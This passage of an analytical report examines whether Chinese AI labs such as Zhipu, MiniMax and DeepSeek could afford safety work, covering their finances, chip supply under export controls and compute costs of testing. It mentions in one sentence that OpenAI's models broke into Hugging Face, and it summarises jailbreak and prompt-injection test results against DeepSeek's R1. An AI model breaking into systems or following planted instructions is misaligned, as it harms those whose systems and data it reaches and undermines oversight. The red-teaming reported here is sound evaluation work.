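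| 20 researchers at 2 million yuan each | Share of research spending | Share of revenue | Share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2024 | 1.8% | 12.8% | 22.7% |
| Zhipu, 2025 | 1.3% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 2.2% | 7.1% | 28.0% |

The team's cost equals 12.8 percent of Zhipu's revenue in 2024 and 1.8 percent of its research spending. The share of research spending is the better guide to whether Zhipu can afford the team, because the company does not have to pay for research out of sales. Its managers decide how to divide a large sum from investors, and the share of research spending measures how much of that money training runs and other researchers would lose to the team. It is also the safety share defined earlier, except for the team's compute, so readers can compare it with Western labs.

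Safety spending as a share of revenue would be a more useful measure if investors withdrew. Zhipu would then have to cut its research spending to about its gross profit of 297 million yuan, and a 40-million-yuan safety team would take up more than an eighth of that. This could happen, but it doesn't explain decisions the company made while investors were still funding it.

Safety researchers need chips as well as salaries. If the 20 researchers used compute in the same proportion as Zhipu's research as a whole, their cost would rise from 40 million to about 140 million yuan (about $20 million), or 4.5 percent of its research spending in 2025. This is probably too high, since testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. The $10 million team in the earlier budget model falls between this estimate and the cost of salaries alone. That $10 million would have been 2.2 percent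 of Zhipu's research spending in 2025 and 4 percent of MiniMax's. The invented startup needed 3.3 percent in its lean year, which is between those two figures, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the real companies.

Both companies made other spending decisions that involved much more money than the imagined team's yearly pay. MiniMax cut its selling and distribution costs from $87 million to $52 million in 2025, saving about six times that pay. Zhipu's general and administrative costs rose by 372 million yuan, partly because it granted more shares to administrative staff. Zhipu's cash outflow averaged 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025, so the team's yearly pay would equal less than four days of it.

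These accounts partly support the thin-margin argument. Zhipu reports that by March 2026 its API prices were 83 percent higher than at the end of 2025 and that demand still exceeded supply. If its prices had been 83 percent higher in 2025 and its sales volume unchanged, Zhipu would have earned about 158 million yuan more. That is only 5 percent of its research budget, but it would pay the 20 researchers four times over. Low prices could easily have cost Zhipu as much as a safety team's budget, but it had raised many times that amount from investors.

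People may be harder to spare than money. A 20-person safety team would equal 3 percent of Zhipu's 657 research staff in June 2025. At MiniMax, which had about 300, it would equal nearly 7 percent, three times the team's share of research spending. The loss would be serious if all 20 came from the core group that builds the main models, which Zixuan Li put at 100 to 200 people at Zhipu. A company could avoid this by hiring from outside, but then the scarcity of trained Chinese safety specialists would matter more than the company's margins.

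### What the filings say about safety and risk

A ChinaTalk writer who read both companies' prospectuses found that Zhipu tries to set itself apart as the only major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety as people abroad understand it. Zhipu also lists safety, performance and user experience among the things it competes on.

Zhipu's results announcement lists twelve of the main risks for shareholders, including competition, regulation, dependence on outside suppliers of compute and the loss of key researchers. None concerns people using its models to do harm. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, may not arrive. According to ChinaTalk, Zhipu expects language models to develop in five stages, the last two being self-perception and consciousness, and warns investors that it can't guarantee reaching those two.

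MiniMax lists misuse among its five most significant risks. It warns that flaws in its technology, or inappropriate use of it by the company or others, could damage its reputation, its finances and society's acceptance of models like its own. It gives far more detail about a copyright suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery over its video generator, and calculates that damages could reach $75 million in the worst case.

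A prospectus lists what might cost investors money, so it covers harm to other people mainly when that harm could lead to a lawsuit or a ban. The absence of biological weapons from both prospectuses is therefore weak evidence about what either company does internally. Still, an investor who read these risk lists would have little reason to ask about frontier safety.

The filings also contain formulas for what makes an AI company valuable. Zhipu multiplies the "upper bound of intelligence" by the number of tokens customers use, and MiniMax multiplies "intelligence density" by "token throughput". Safety work doesn't directly raise any of these factors, though a model that customers trusted more might sell more tokens. Managers who believe these formulas, and who answer to shareholders who have read them, would put spare money into capability and serving capacity. This supports the view that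 weak demand limits safety spending, and suggests that investors, like customers and regulators, don't ask for frontier tests.

MiniMax's biggest product is a companion app, which raises the question of users' emotional dependence. In its prospectus, the company looks forward to a "'Her'-style moment" when everyone has an AI companion, a reference to the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system. ChinaTalk found some acknowledgement of the legal risks of companion apps in the prospectus, but otherwise a "sunny attitude" to emotional dependence on them. MiniMax describes its research staff as divided into groups for text, images and video, audio, computing infrastructure and products. It doesn't mention a safety group, though safety staff could work in any of these. The company pays outside firms for content moderation.

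### What the companies planned to do with the listing money

Zhipu told investors that it would use about 70 percent of the proceeds from its share sale for research into general-purpose models, 10 percent for the platform where it sells them, 10 percent for business partners and strategic investments, and 10 percent for working capital. Qi, in *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*, gave the expected net proceeds as HK$4.17 billion. The final sum was about HK$4.9 billion, according to The Bamboo Works.

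MiniMax's *Global Offering*, the final version of its prospectus, allocates about 70 percent of the proceeds to research on its models over five years, 20 percent to its consumer apps and business platform, and 10 percent to working capital. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, reported that about 90 percent of an expected HK$3.8 billion would go to research, presumably by counting product development as research.

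Neither plan has a separate category for safety, but either company could fund safety research on its own models under model research. Zhipu's 10 percent for general purposes alone comes to about 440 million yuan, enough to pay the imagined team for eleven years.

Zhipu's cash, deposits and short-term investments at the end of 2025, together with its listing proceeds, came to about 7.3 billion yuan, enough for 22 months at the rate it used cash in early 2025. Employing the 20 researchers would have shortened that by about a week. As of May 29, 2026, Zhipu still had HK$2.84 billion of the listing proceeds, and The Bamboo Works concluded that it proposed the Shanghai listing more because of competition and long-term planning than because it needed cash immediately. MiniMax had $1.05 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, before it received its listing proceeds, and had expected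 to use about $28 million a month that year.

Both companies had slack in the ordinary sense of the word, though either could have said that it needed all the money to stay competitive. Zhipu said in its results that computing power had been short since February 2026 and that it would keep increasing its investment. But a lab that holds billions of yuan for future training has at least chosen when to spend it, and it could take 40 million yuan from that reserve without delaying a model.

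### How typical the two companies are

Zhipu and MiniMax are two of nine companies, and their margins may not be typical of the others. Neither earns most of its revenue by selling tokens to Chinese developers, the market where the price war was worst. In 2025, Zhipu's API brought in 26 percent of its revenue, and MiniMax's business platform brought in 33 percent. A startup that depended on Chinese API sales could have had much lower overall margins, or much higher ones if its models were as cheap to run as DeepSeek's.

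Listed companies are also ones that investors were willing to back. Zhipu and MiniMax both used a Hong Kong route for specialist technology companies that can't meet the exchange's usual financial tests. The easier of that route's two categories requires at least HK$250 million in annual revenue, which MiniMax reached only in 2025. Some private labs may have raised more than MiniMax, while others may be much poorer. For a lab with only $50 million a year for research, the 20 researchers would take 11 percent of the budget before any spending on chips, and a manager could reasonably call that unaffordable.

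The tech groups could easily pay for a 40-million-yuan team, but their published accounts don't separate AI research from everything else, so outsiders can't calculate the table's ratios for them.

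## Compute under export controls and what safety work would take from it

Zhipu and MiniMax had enough money for a safety team, but a lab also needs chips. Since 2022 the United States has limited which chips Chinese companies can get. No Chinese lab appears to publish how much compute it gives to safety work. Comparing a lab's total compute with what each kind of safety work uses can show which work the lab has enough compute for, but not whether it does that work.

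### Where Chinese labs get their chips

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it stopped Chinese companies from ordering them through affiliates abroad, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Since December 2024 it has also banned sales of the very fast memory these chips need, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Chinese labs still have three legal sources: Nvidia chips sold under licence, Chinese-made chips, and rented chips in foreign data centres.

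In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny applications to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best, and began reviewing them case by case. The conditions included a 25 percent tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number going to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

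Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached the mainland. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official who told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why. American rules are therefore only one cause of the shortage. The Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips and has kept out some Nvidia chips that Washington had approved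 for export.

Domestic chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of American production. David Feith's text for the Hudson Institute gives the figures behind that estimate, in which Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips and the United States about 6.89 million.

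The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, but its CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million, too much for smaller developers. The wait for chips will probably get longer, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026).

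Chinese firms have got around the controls mainly by renting compute. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research, told The Straits Times that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules.

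In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equal to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed, and some operators with Chinese customers must obtain permission by February 17, 2027.

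80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they were using about 2,400 chips for one model, more than three times the new limit.

The rule will hurt some labs more than others. In Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. An analyst at Maybank expects the tech groups to cope best and startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because the startups would have to rent from their rivals.

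### How large the gap is

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The comparison uses Epoch's own database of AI companies and measures dollars, not chips. Labs can pay different hourly prices for chips, so the gap in chips could be somewhat larger or smaller.

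The startups' accounts allow a rough check of the ratio. If Zhipu's research compute cost as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about $470 million. A ratio of at least ten to one would then put Anthropic's spending at $4.7 billion or more. The ratio does not cover ByteDance or Alibaba, which have far more chips than either startup.

Estimates for China as a whole count chips, usually in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts other chips into the computing power of Nvidia's H100.

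- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and arrived at about 2.7 million.
- A day later a second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The author calls this method less precise and already knew the first result, so the close agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.
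- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Ownership leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent.

Smuggling makes all totals for China's compute uncertain. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which allows for what investigators missed. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

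Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of ChinaTalk's figure for the whole of China. Epoch produces such figures by running simulations with many possible values for each uncertain input, and its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that the central estimate is the median result. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, says in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours says the United States alone has roughly 16 times as much. The two ratios cannot both be right, but both put the gap at ten to one or more.

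The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although compute alone would put them about 13 months behind. It attributes much of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute or less can therefore have a model that needs nearly the same tests.

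### Lin Junyang on delivery

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then of Alibaba's Qwen team, contrasted OpenAI's research effort with Alibaba's position, saying that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". Delivery here means running finished models for customers. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the remarks, adds that people at Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views. TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, also reports Lin saying that day-to-day delivery was tying up computing resources at the expense of research and development.

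This is the best testimony that a shortage of chips squeezes research at a Chinese developer, but Lin was talking about research in general and gave no figures. The contrast with OpenAI is also mostly one of scale. Epoch estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, so it also used a great deal for delivery but had far more left for research.

Lin's description probably fits a cloud company better than a startup. Alibaba sells computing to other businesses, and Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that revenue from its AI cloud and compute services rose 53 percent in a year. Zhipu spent about 427 million yuan on serving customers in all of 2025, little more than a third of what it spent on compute for research in the first six months, so serving customers did not keep it from doing research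 that year. The balance must have shifted in 2026, when demand for Zhipu's models exceeded what it could supply.

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was also less definite than Lin about what holds AI back. He said in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that the main bottleneck shifts over time between algorithms, data and compute.

### What each kind of safety work uses

Published compute costs for safety work are rare, so most of the figures below are rough calculations. They reuse the Kimi K3 test described earlier, in which a server with eight B300 chips read about 4 million tokens and wrote about 4 million an hour, for about $72 an hour. K3 is one of the largest open models, so most labs' costs would be lower. The figures leave out salaries.

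**Capability tests** measure whether a model can help with something dangerous. Question-and-answer tests cost almost nothing to run. If a lab gave its model 350 virology questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and asked each one ten times with 20,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the model would write 70 million tokens. That would take one server about 17 hours and cost about $1,200.

Tests of whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack use far more compute. Giving a model ten attempts at each of 15 simulated networks, with a generous 100 million tokens per attempt, half read and half written, would cost about $133,000. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by Princeton researchers, reported in 2025 that 21,730 runs of AI agents on ordinary tasks cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each.

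Red-teaming means attacking a model to find ways past its safeguards. When people do it, their labor is the main cost. Anthropic had outside testers spend an estimated 3,000 hours attacking one of its safeguards. At 100,000 tokens read and written per hour, that testing would use about $5,000 of compute. Automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another and a third judges the answers, costs more in compute. A million conversations of 5,000 tokens each way would cost about $270,000 if all three models were as large as K3.

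Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is part of post-training, the stage after the model's initial training on a huge body of text. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. If safety examples made up a twentieth of that work, they would use nearly 3 percent of a lab's compute. The figure for a Chinese lab could be much lower, because it already has to train its models to refuse political questions, and adding examples about viruses or malware to the same process would take little extra compute.

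**Interpretability** research can take very little compute or a great deal, because researchers can choose which model to study. Google DeepMind said that Gemma Scope, a set of tools it published in 2024 for looking inside its open Gemma models, used about 15 percent of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter version. The same work on a flagship model would take a lot of compute. A lab short of money could learn a good deal from its smaller models, though the results might not apply to the flagship.

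**Classifiers** are smaller models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. They are the only kind of safety work discussed here that needs more compute with every customer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in its tests but added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to answer users. A lab whose servers were already full would have to turn away about 19 of every 100 requests to run them. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer design that adds about 1 percent. A check that uses very little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

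Classifiers take a bigger share of compute at a lab that sells small, cheap models, because a classifier of a given size is larger relative to the model it guards. They also don't protect published weights, so an open-weight lab gets less safety from this spending than a closed one. Safety training remains in published weights, but skilled users can remove much of it with further training.

The table applies these figures to a hypothetical lab that spends $300 million a year on research compute and $100 million on serving users. The research figure is slightly less than Zhipu would have spent in 2025 at its first-half rate. The flagship's training run is assumed to take a fifth of the research compute, though Epoch says only that Zhipu and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

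| Safety work | Compute cost | Share of the lab's compute | What it takes chips from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests on one flagship | $0.13 million | 0.03% | Almost nothing, if run in quiet hours |
| Automated red-teaming of one flagship | $0.27 million | 0.07% | Almost nothing, if run in quiet hours |
| Classifiers, 2026 design | $1 million a year | 0.25% | Paying users |
| Interpretability on the flagship | $9 million | 2.3% | Other experiments |
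| Safety training | $11 million | 2.8% | Other training |
| Classifiers, 2025 design | $24 million a year | 5.9% | Paying users |

The order of the last three rows is uncertain because a different assumption could easily halve or double any of them. Such a change would not close the gap between them and the first two rows.

A lab short of compute could therefore run capability tests, red-teaming and the newer kind of classifier, which together would take about a third of one percent of its compute. The tests can also wait until chips are idle. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, which suggests that it has some spare capacity then, and 100 servers could finish the capability tests in about three nights.

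The compute needed to test a model depends on how much the model takes to run, not on how much the lab has. A lab with ten times as much compute would therefore use the same amount to test a similar model. Testing takes a larger share of the smaller lab's compute, but that share is still small, at 0.03 percent.

The compute shortage limits original safety research more, because that research needs many experiments and most of them lead nowhere. Interpretability work on a lab's flagship model and studies of deception in large models compete for compute with experiments that might improve the next release. Qian writes that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese labs less free to try new ideas, and this presumably applies to safety researchers too. Scarce chips are therefore a fair explanation when a Chinese lab publishes fewer ambitious safety papers than Anthropic.

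Staff are the main cost of testing. Schneider puts the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at about $10 million and that of its British counterpart at about $50 million. These are rough figures from a podcast, and he cited them as evidence that the agencies are too small for their task. But each budget covers work on several companies' models, and CAISI's is less than 3 percent of the invented lab's compute bill.

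### Whether more chips would mean more safety work

Graylin's contacts in Shanghai argued that export controls harm safety. When chips are short, the argument goes, managers first protect the customers who bring in revenue, then the next model, and only then work with no immediate return, so each new restriction would cut safety work first. Lin's account of delivery work leaving less room for research fits this argument.

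The usual reply is that a lab would spend extra chips on better models, and Chinese companies' own statements support this. TrendForce reports that the Qwen team planned to scale its models beyond 10 trillion parameters. After the November rule, Tencent's president said that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that the companies' next flagship models might be late, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. None of these reports mentions a company having to give up a safety test, but this omission is weak evidence because investors and reporters ask about models.

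Abundant chips evidently do not ensure that a lab uses enough of them for safety. Meta and xAI, as noted earlier, do poorly on safety even though they face no export controls. Schneider said he would once have expected a leading lab to move compute and staff to safety whenever its models became more powerful than it could control. He was less sure after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI has more compute than almost anyone. Still, OpenAI publishes far more safety work than any Chinese lab.

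The costs in the table are a stronger reason to doubt that controls prevent basic testing. The November rule still lets a Chinese lab rent up to about 750 H100s from a foreign data centre without triggering the new licence requirement. Even if those chips ran at a fifth of the B300's speed, they would finish the capability tests in a little over four days. A company that received 10,000 H200s in 2026 could have run them in less than a working day.

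Tighter controls could help safety work by slowing releases. If major releases came a year apart, a lab would have fewer models to test and would less often have to redo its safeguards for a new version, the problem that Zixuan Li of Zhipu raised. The delay would also give testers more time before launch, unless managers used all of it to catch up.

Nobody has yet observed how a Chinese lab's safety work changes when its chip supply does. The H200 deliveries can't show this yet, because SemiAnalysis stopped counting published results on September 15, only weeks after the first chips arrived. The February 2027 deadline will be a rough natural experiment, since it should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than Zhipu and DeepSeek. But all four already publish almost no safety work, so a further drop would be hard to detect. An increase after a lab gained chips would be much easier to detect, so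 loosening the controls would be a better test than tightening them.

A licence could also reserve chips for safety testing. A lab that already does a lot of safety work could move that work to the reserved chips and use its own for training, so the condition might add little testing. If a lab does no safety work, any tests it ran on the reserved chips would be new. American officials would still need some way to check what the lab was running.

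The American case for the controls does not depend on what Chinese labs do about safety. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling China more H200s because they would help its labs catch up with the leading American models. Qian describes another argument, made by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a longer lead would give American companies room to slow down and make their own models safer. She doubts this would work, because the people she met in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. If Amodei is right, controls could make AI safer overall even if they reduced safety work in China, so evidence of that reduction would not settle whether to keep them.

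## DeepSeek, a lab paid for by a hedge fund

If low prices keep Chinese labs from doing frontier safety work, a lab that doesn't depend on income from its models should do more of it. DeepSeek was such a lab. From its founding in 2023 until June 2026 it took no outside investment, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controlled High-Flyer, a trading firm that could pay for DeepSeek's staff and chips. This section judges DeepSeek's safety work by what it published about safety alongside its main models, which doesn't show what it tested in private.

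### High-Flyer's income and chips

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models choose its trades. According to Peter Fisk's short business profile *Liang Wenfeng*, Liang co-founded it in 2015 with university classmates, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). ChinaTalk put the fund's value at $8 billion in late 2024. The news site Catenaa says the fund now manages about $10 billion and returned 56.6 percent in 2025.

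Most of that money presumably belongs to clients, and High-Flyer doesn't appear to publish what it earns from managing it. Funds like this commonly charge 1 percent a year plus 20 percent of any gains. If High-Flyer does too, growing 56.6 percent in a year to reach $10 billion would have meant a gain of about $3.6 billion and roughly $800 million in fees. That is more than four times the combined 2025 revenue of Zhipu and MiniMax. The $10 million safety team in the earlier budget model would have cost a little over 1 percent of those fees.

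Accounts differ on whose money DeepSeek was spending. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* says all of it came from High-Flyer's balance sheet, while *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) describes it as Liang's personal wealth. The difference matters little for this test, because in both accounts Liang decided how to spend the money and none of it came from customers. Neither account gives DeepSeek's annual budget.

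High-Flyer also had chips. Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article and interview from the Chinese business press, describes a first cluster of 1,100 graphics chips and a second of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which cost about 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer built the second cluster before the export controls began. One billion yuan would pay the 20 hypothetical safety researchers from the earlier example for 25 years.

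Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek acquired later differ. ChinaTalk cited a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the lab could use more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reported that Liang apparently told investors in May 2026 that the lab's computing resources equalled roughly 20,000 H100s. The two figures may conflict less than they seem, because the Hopper generation includes weaker versions that Nvidia made for China.

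### The 545 percent profit

In early 2025, DeepSeek published a calculation of what it could earn from inference. If it had charged R1's list price for every token its models processed on an average day, it would have taken in $562,027. Renting the chips would have cost about $87,000, leaving a profit of 545 percent of that cost, or a gross margin of about 85 percent.

DeepSeek never earned that much. As it explained at the time, its website and app were free, it charged less for V3 than for R1, and it gave discounts at night. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* repeats the figure as though the lab had earned it, whereas *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) correctly calls it theoretical. The calculation also leaves out research and salaries.

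R1's list price was well above the cost of serving a customer, whereas Liang had described only a small margin above costs for V2 in 2024. The lab was therefore sheltered both by an owner that could cover its losses and by losing little or nothing on each paying customer. By June 2026, according to Yang and colleagues, its annualized revenue was at least $400 million. At the 82.9 percent margin reported for the first seven months of 2026, that would leave about $330 million a year after the cost of serving customers, and a $10 million safety team would take 3 percent of it.

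### What Liang said about money and chips

Liang gave his fullest public account of DeepSeek's constraints to Waves in July 2024. Asked whether he planned to raise capital, he said he had no short-term plans to do so, that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Earlier he had said that Chinese companies in general had enough capital for innovation but lacked confidence and knew too little about organising talented people.

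Liang probably meant it when he said he didn't need outside capital. A founder who hasn't raised money has some reason to say that, but Liang turned down outside capital for almost two more years.

His answer separates two economic explanations, thin margins and scarce compute, that usually apply together. Zhipu has thin margins on its API and too few chips, so either could explain its weak safety record. DeepSeek was also short of chips, but it did not depend on customers.

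Other parts of the interview make even the chip shortage look less restrictive. Liang said that researchers could work with whomever they liked and that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval, so a researcher could apparently have run a few hundred virology questions through V2 without asking a manager. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers and that researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work.

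By May 2026 money had begun to matter a little. Liang spent almost four hours answering questions from the investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, and a transcript later leaked. Bloomberg, whose report Fortune (2026) carried, had not verified the transcript, and The Low Down, a newsletter that translated part of it, notes that Liang has not confirmed the recording. According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek did not have enough capital for the high-quality data labelling (writing and checking the examples a model learns from) that American labs pay for. But when an investor asked whether the new money would speed this up, he said the existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible and the bottleneck was time.

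Liang also told investors that differences in computing power explained all the differences between Chinese and American labs in talent, models and applications, according to minutes seen by Yicai Global (*DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). Both statements suggest that he sees chips as a bigger constraint than money.

### Outside investors in 2026

The first round closed in June and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) lists 20 billion yuan from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from a national AI investment fund. Catenaa reports that most investors joined a partnership run by Liang, accepted a five-year lock-up and received no votes. Only the state fund got direct equity and a vote.

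Liang then paused a second round in July, partly out of anger at the leak. The round went ahead later. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) put its size at roughly 100 billion yuan and DeepSeek's implied value at $86 billion in November. Liang still held 67.4 percent.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change of policy to Claude Mythos, which "spooked" DeepSeek. DeepSeek could live on High-Flyer's money while models were cheaper to develop, but it evidently could not expect to keep up with Anthropic that way. It is therefore a clean test only from roughly 2023 through May 2026. All the models discussed below, including V4, came out in that period.

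### From the first model to R1

DeepSeek's early reports describe some safety work, and the lab did more of it at the start than later. The January 2024 report on its first general language model describes a panel of 20 experts, assembled when the lab was less than a year old, who wrote 2,400 questions on subjects such as discrimination, crime and privacy. The model scored about as well on them as OpenAI's models did. The questions tested for harmful answers in general, not for whether the model could help an expert build a weapon.

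The V2 report of May 2024 describes how DeepSeek used 1.5 million example conversations, 300,000 of them for safety, to turn the raw model into an assistant. The report does not break down the safety conversations, many of which were probably included to meet Chinese content rules. It gives no results from safety tests.

The V3 report of December 2024 has no safety evaluation. According to the report, DeepSeek used "constitutional AI", a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic developed the method to make models less harmful, but DeepSeek used it mainly to improve answers in areas where no simple rule can tell a good one from a bad one.

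The original R1 report, from January 2025, mentions safety in two places. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek applied a reward for harmlessness to the whole response, including the model's visible reasoning. The report also says that R1 did worse than V3 on a set of factual questions in Chinese because, after safety training, it refused to answer some of them. R1 scored 63.7 percent, and DeepSeek said it would have scored above 70 percent without this training. So the lab was willing to give up some measured performance, at least for safety as Chinese regulators understand it. The original report has no tests for biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks.

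### Tests by outsiders

R1 attracted wide attention, and outsiders tested it within days. Researchers at the network company Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, used an automatic jailbreaking method to test R1 on 50 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. R1 complied with all 50, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with about a quarter. The researchers said their tests cost less than $50.

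The US government's testing centre, CAISI, did a larger study in September 2025 on an updated version of R1. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American comparison models. AI agents running on R1 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI was hardly a neutral examiner, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and its report urged caution about Chinese models. But Cisco had reached a similar finding on jailbreaks, and DeepSeek soon did too.

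The price of Cisco's test is harder to reconcile with the economic explanation, because DeepSeek could have found the weakness before launch for very little money. Fixing it would have cost more and might have made the model less useful.

### The evaluation in *Nature*

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplement includes DeepSeek's most detailed safety evaluation, which has four main parts.

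1. DeepSeek ran R1 and several rivals, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, on six public safety tests. These cover discrimination, violent and illegal requests, and refusals of harmless questions.
2. It wrote its own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, spread over 28 kinds of harm.
3. It tested how far R1's safety held up in 50 languages.
4. It repeated harmful questions with jailbreaks wrapped around them.

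DeepSeek ran each part with and without its "risk control system", a filter around the model. The filter first compares a conversation with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, a copy of V3 reads the conversation and judges whether the service should withdraw the answer.

The paper rates R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did badly on HarmBench partly because it reproduced copyrighted song lyrics on request. On the test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers about 25 percent of the time without a jailbreak and about 86 percent with one. With the filter running, the jailbreak figure fell to about 4 percent.

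Like the classifiers discussed earlier, the filter does not protect published weights, so the 86 percent figure applies to anyone who downloads them. DeepSeek acknowledged this and advised developers who use its open models to add similar controls. The advice came with the evaluation in September, eight months after the lab published R1's weights.

Peer reviewers probably had a large influence on the evaluation. *Nature* reported that the DeepSeek team had added detail, including on safety, in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek therefore did thorough work once an outside body it wanted to satisfy asked for it, even though its prices and margins had not changed. This fits the explanation that the gap comes from weak demand for such work at least as well as it fits a financial one.

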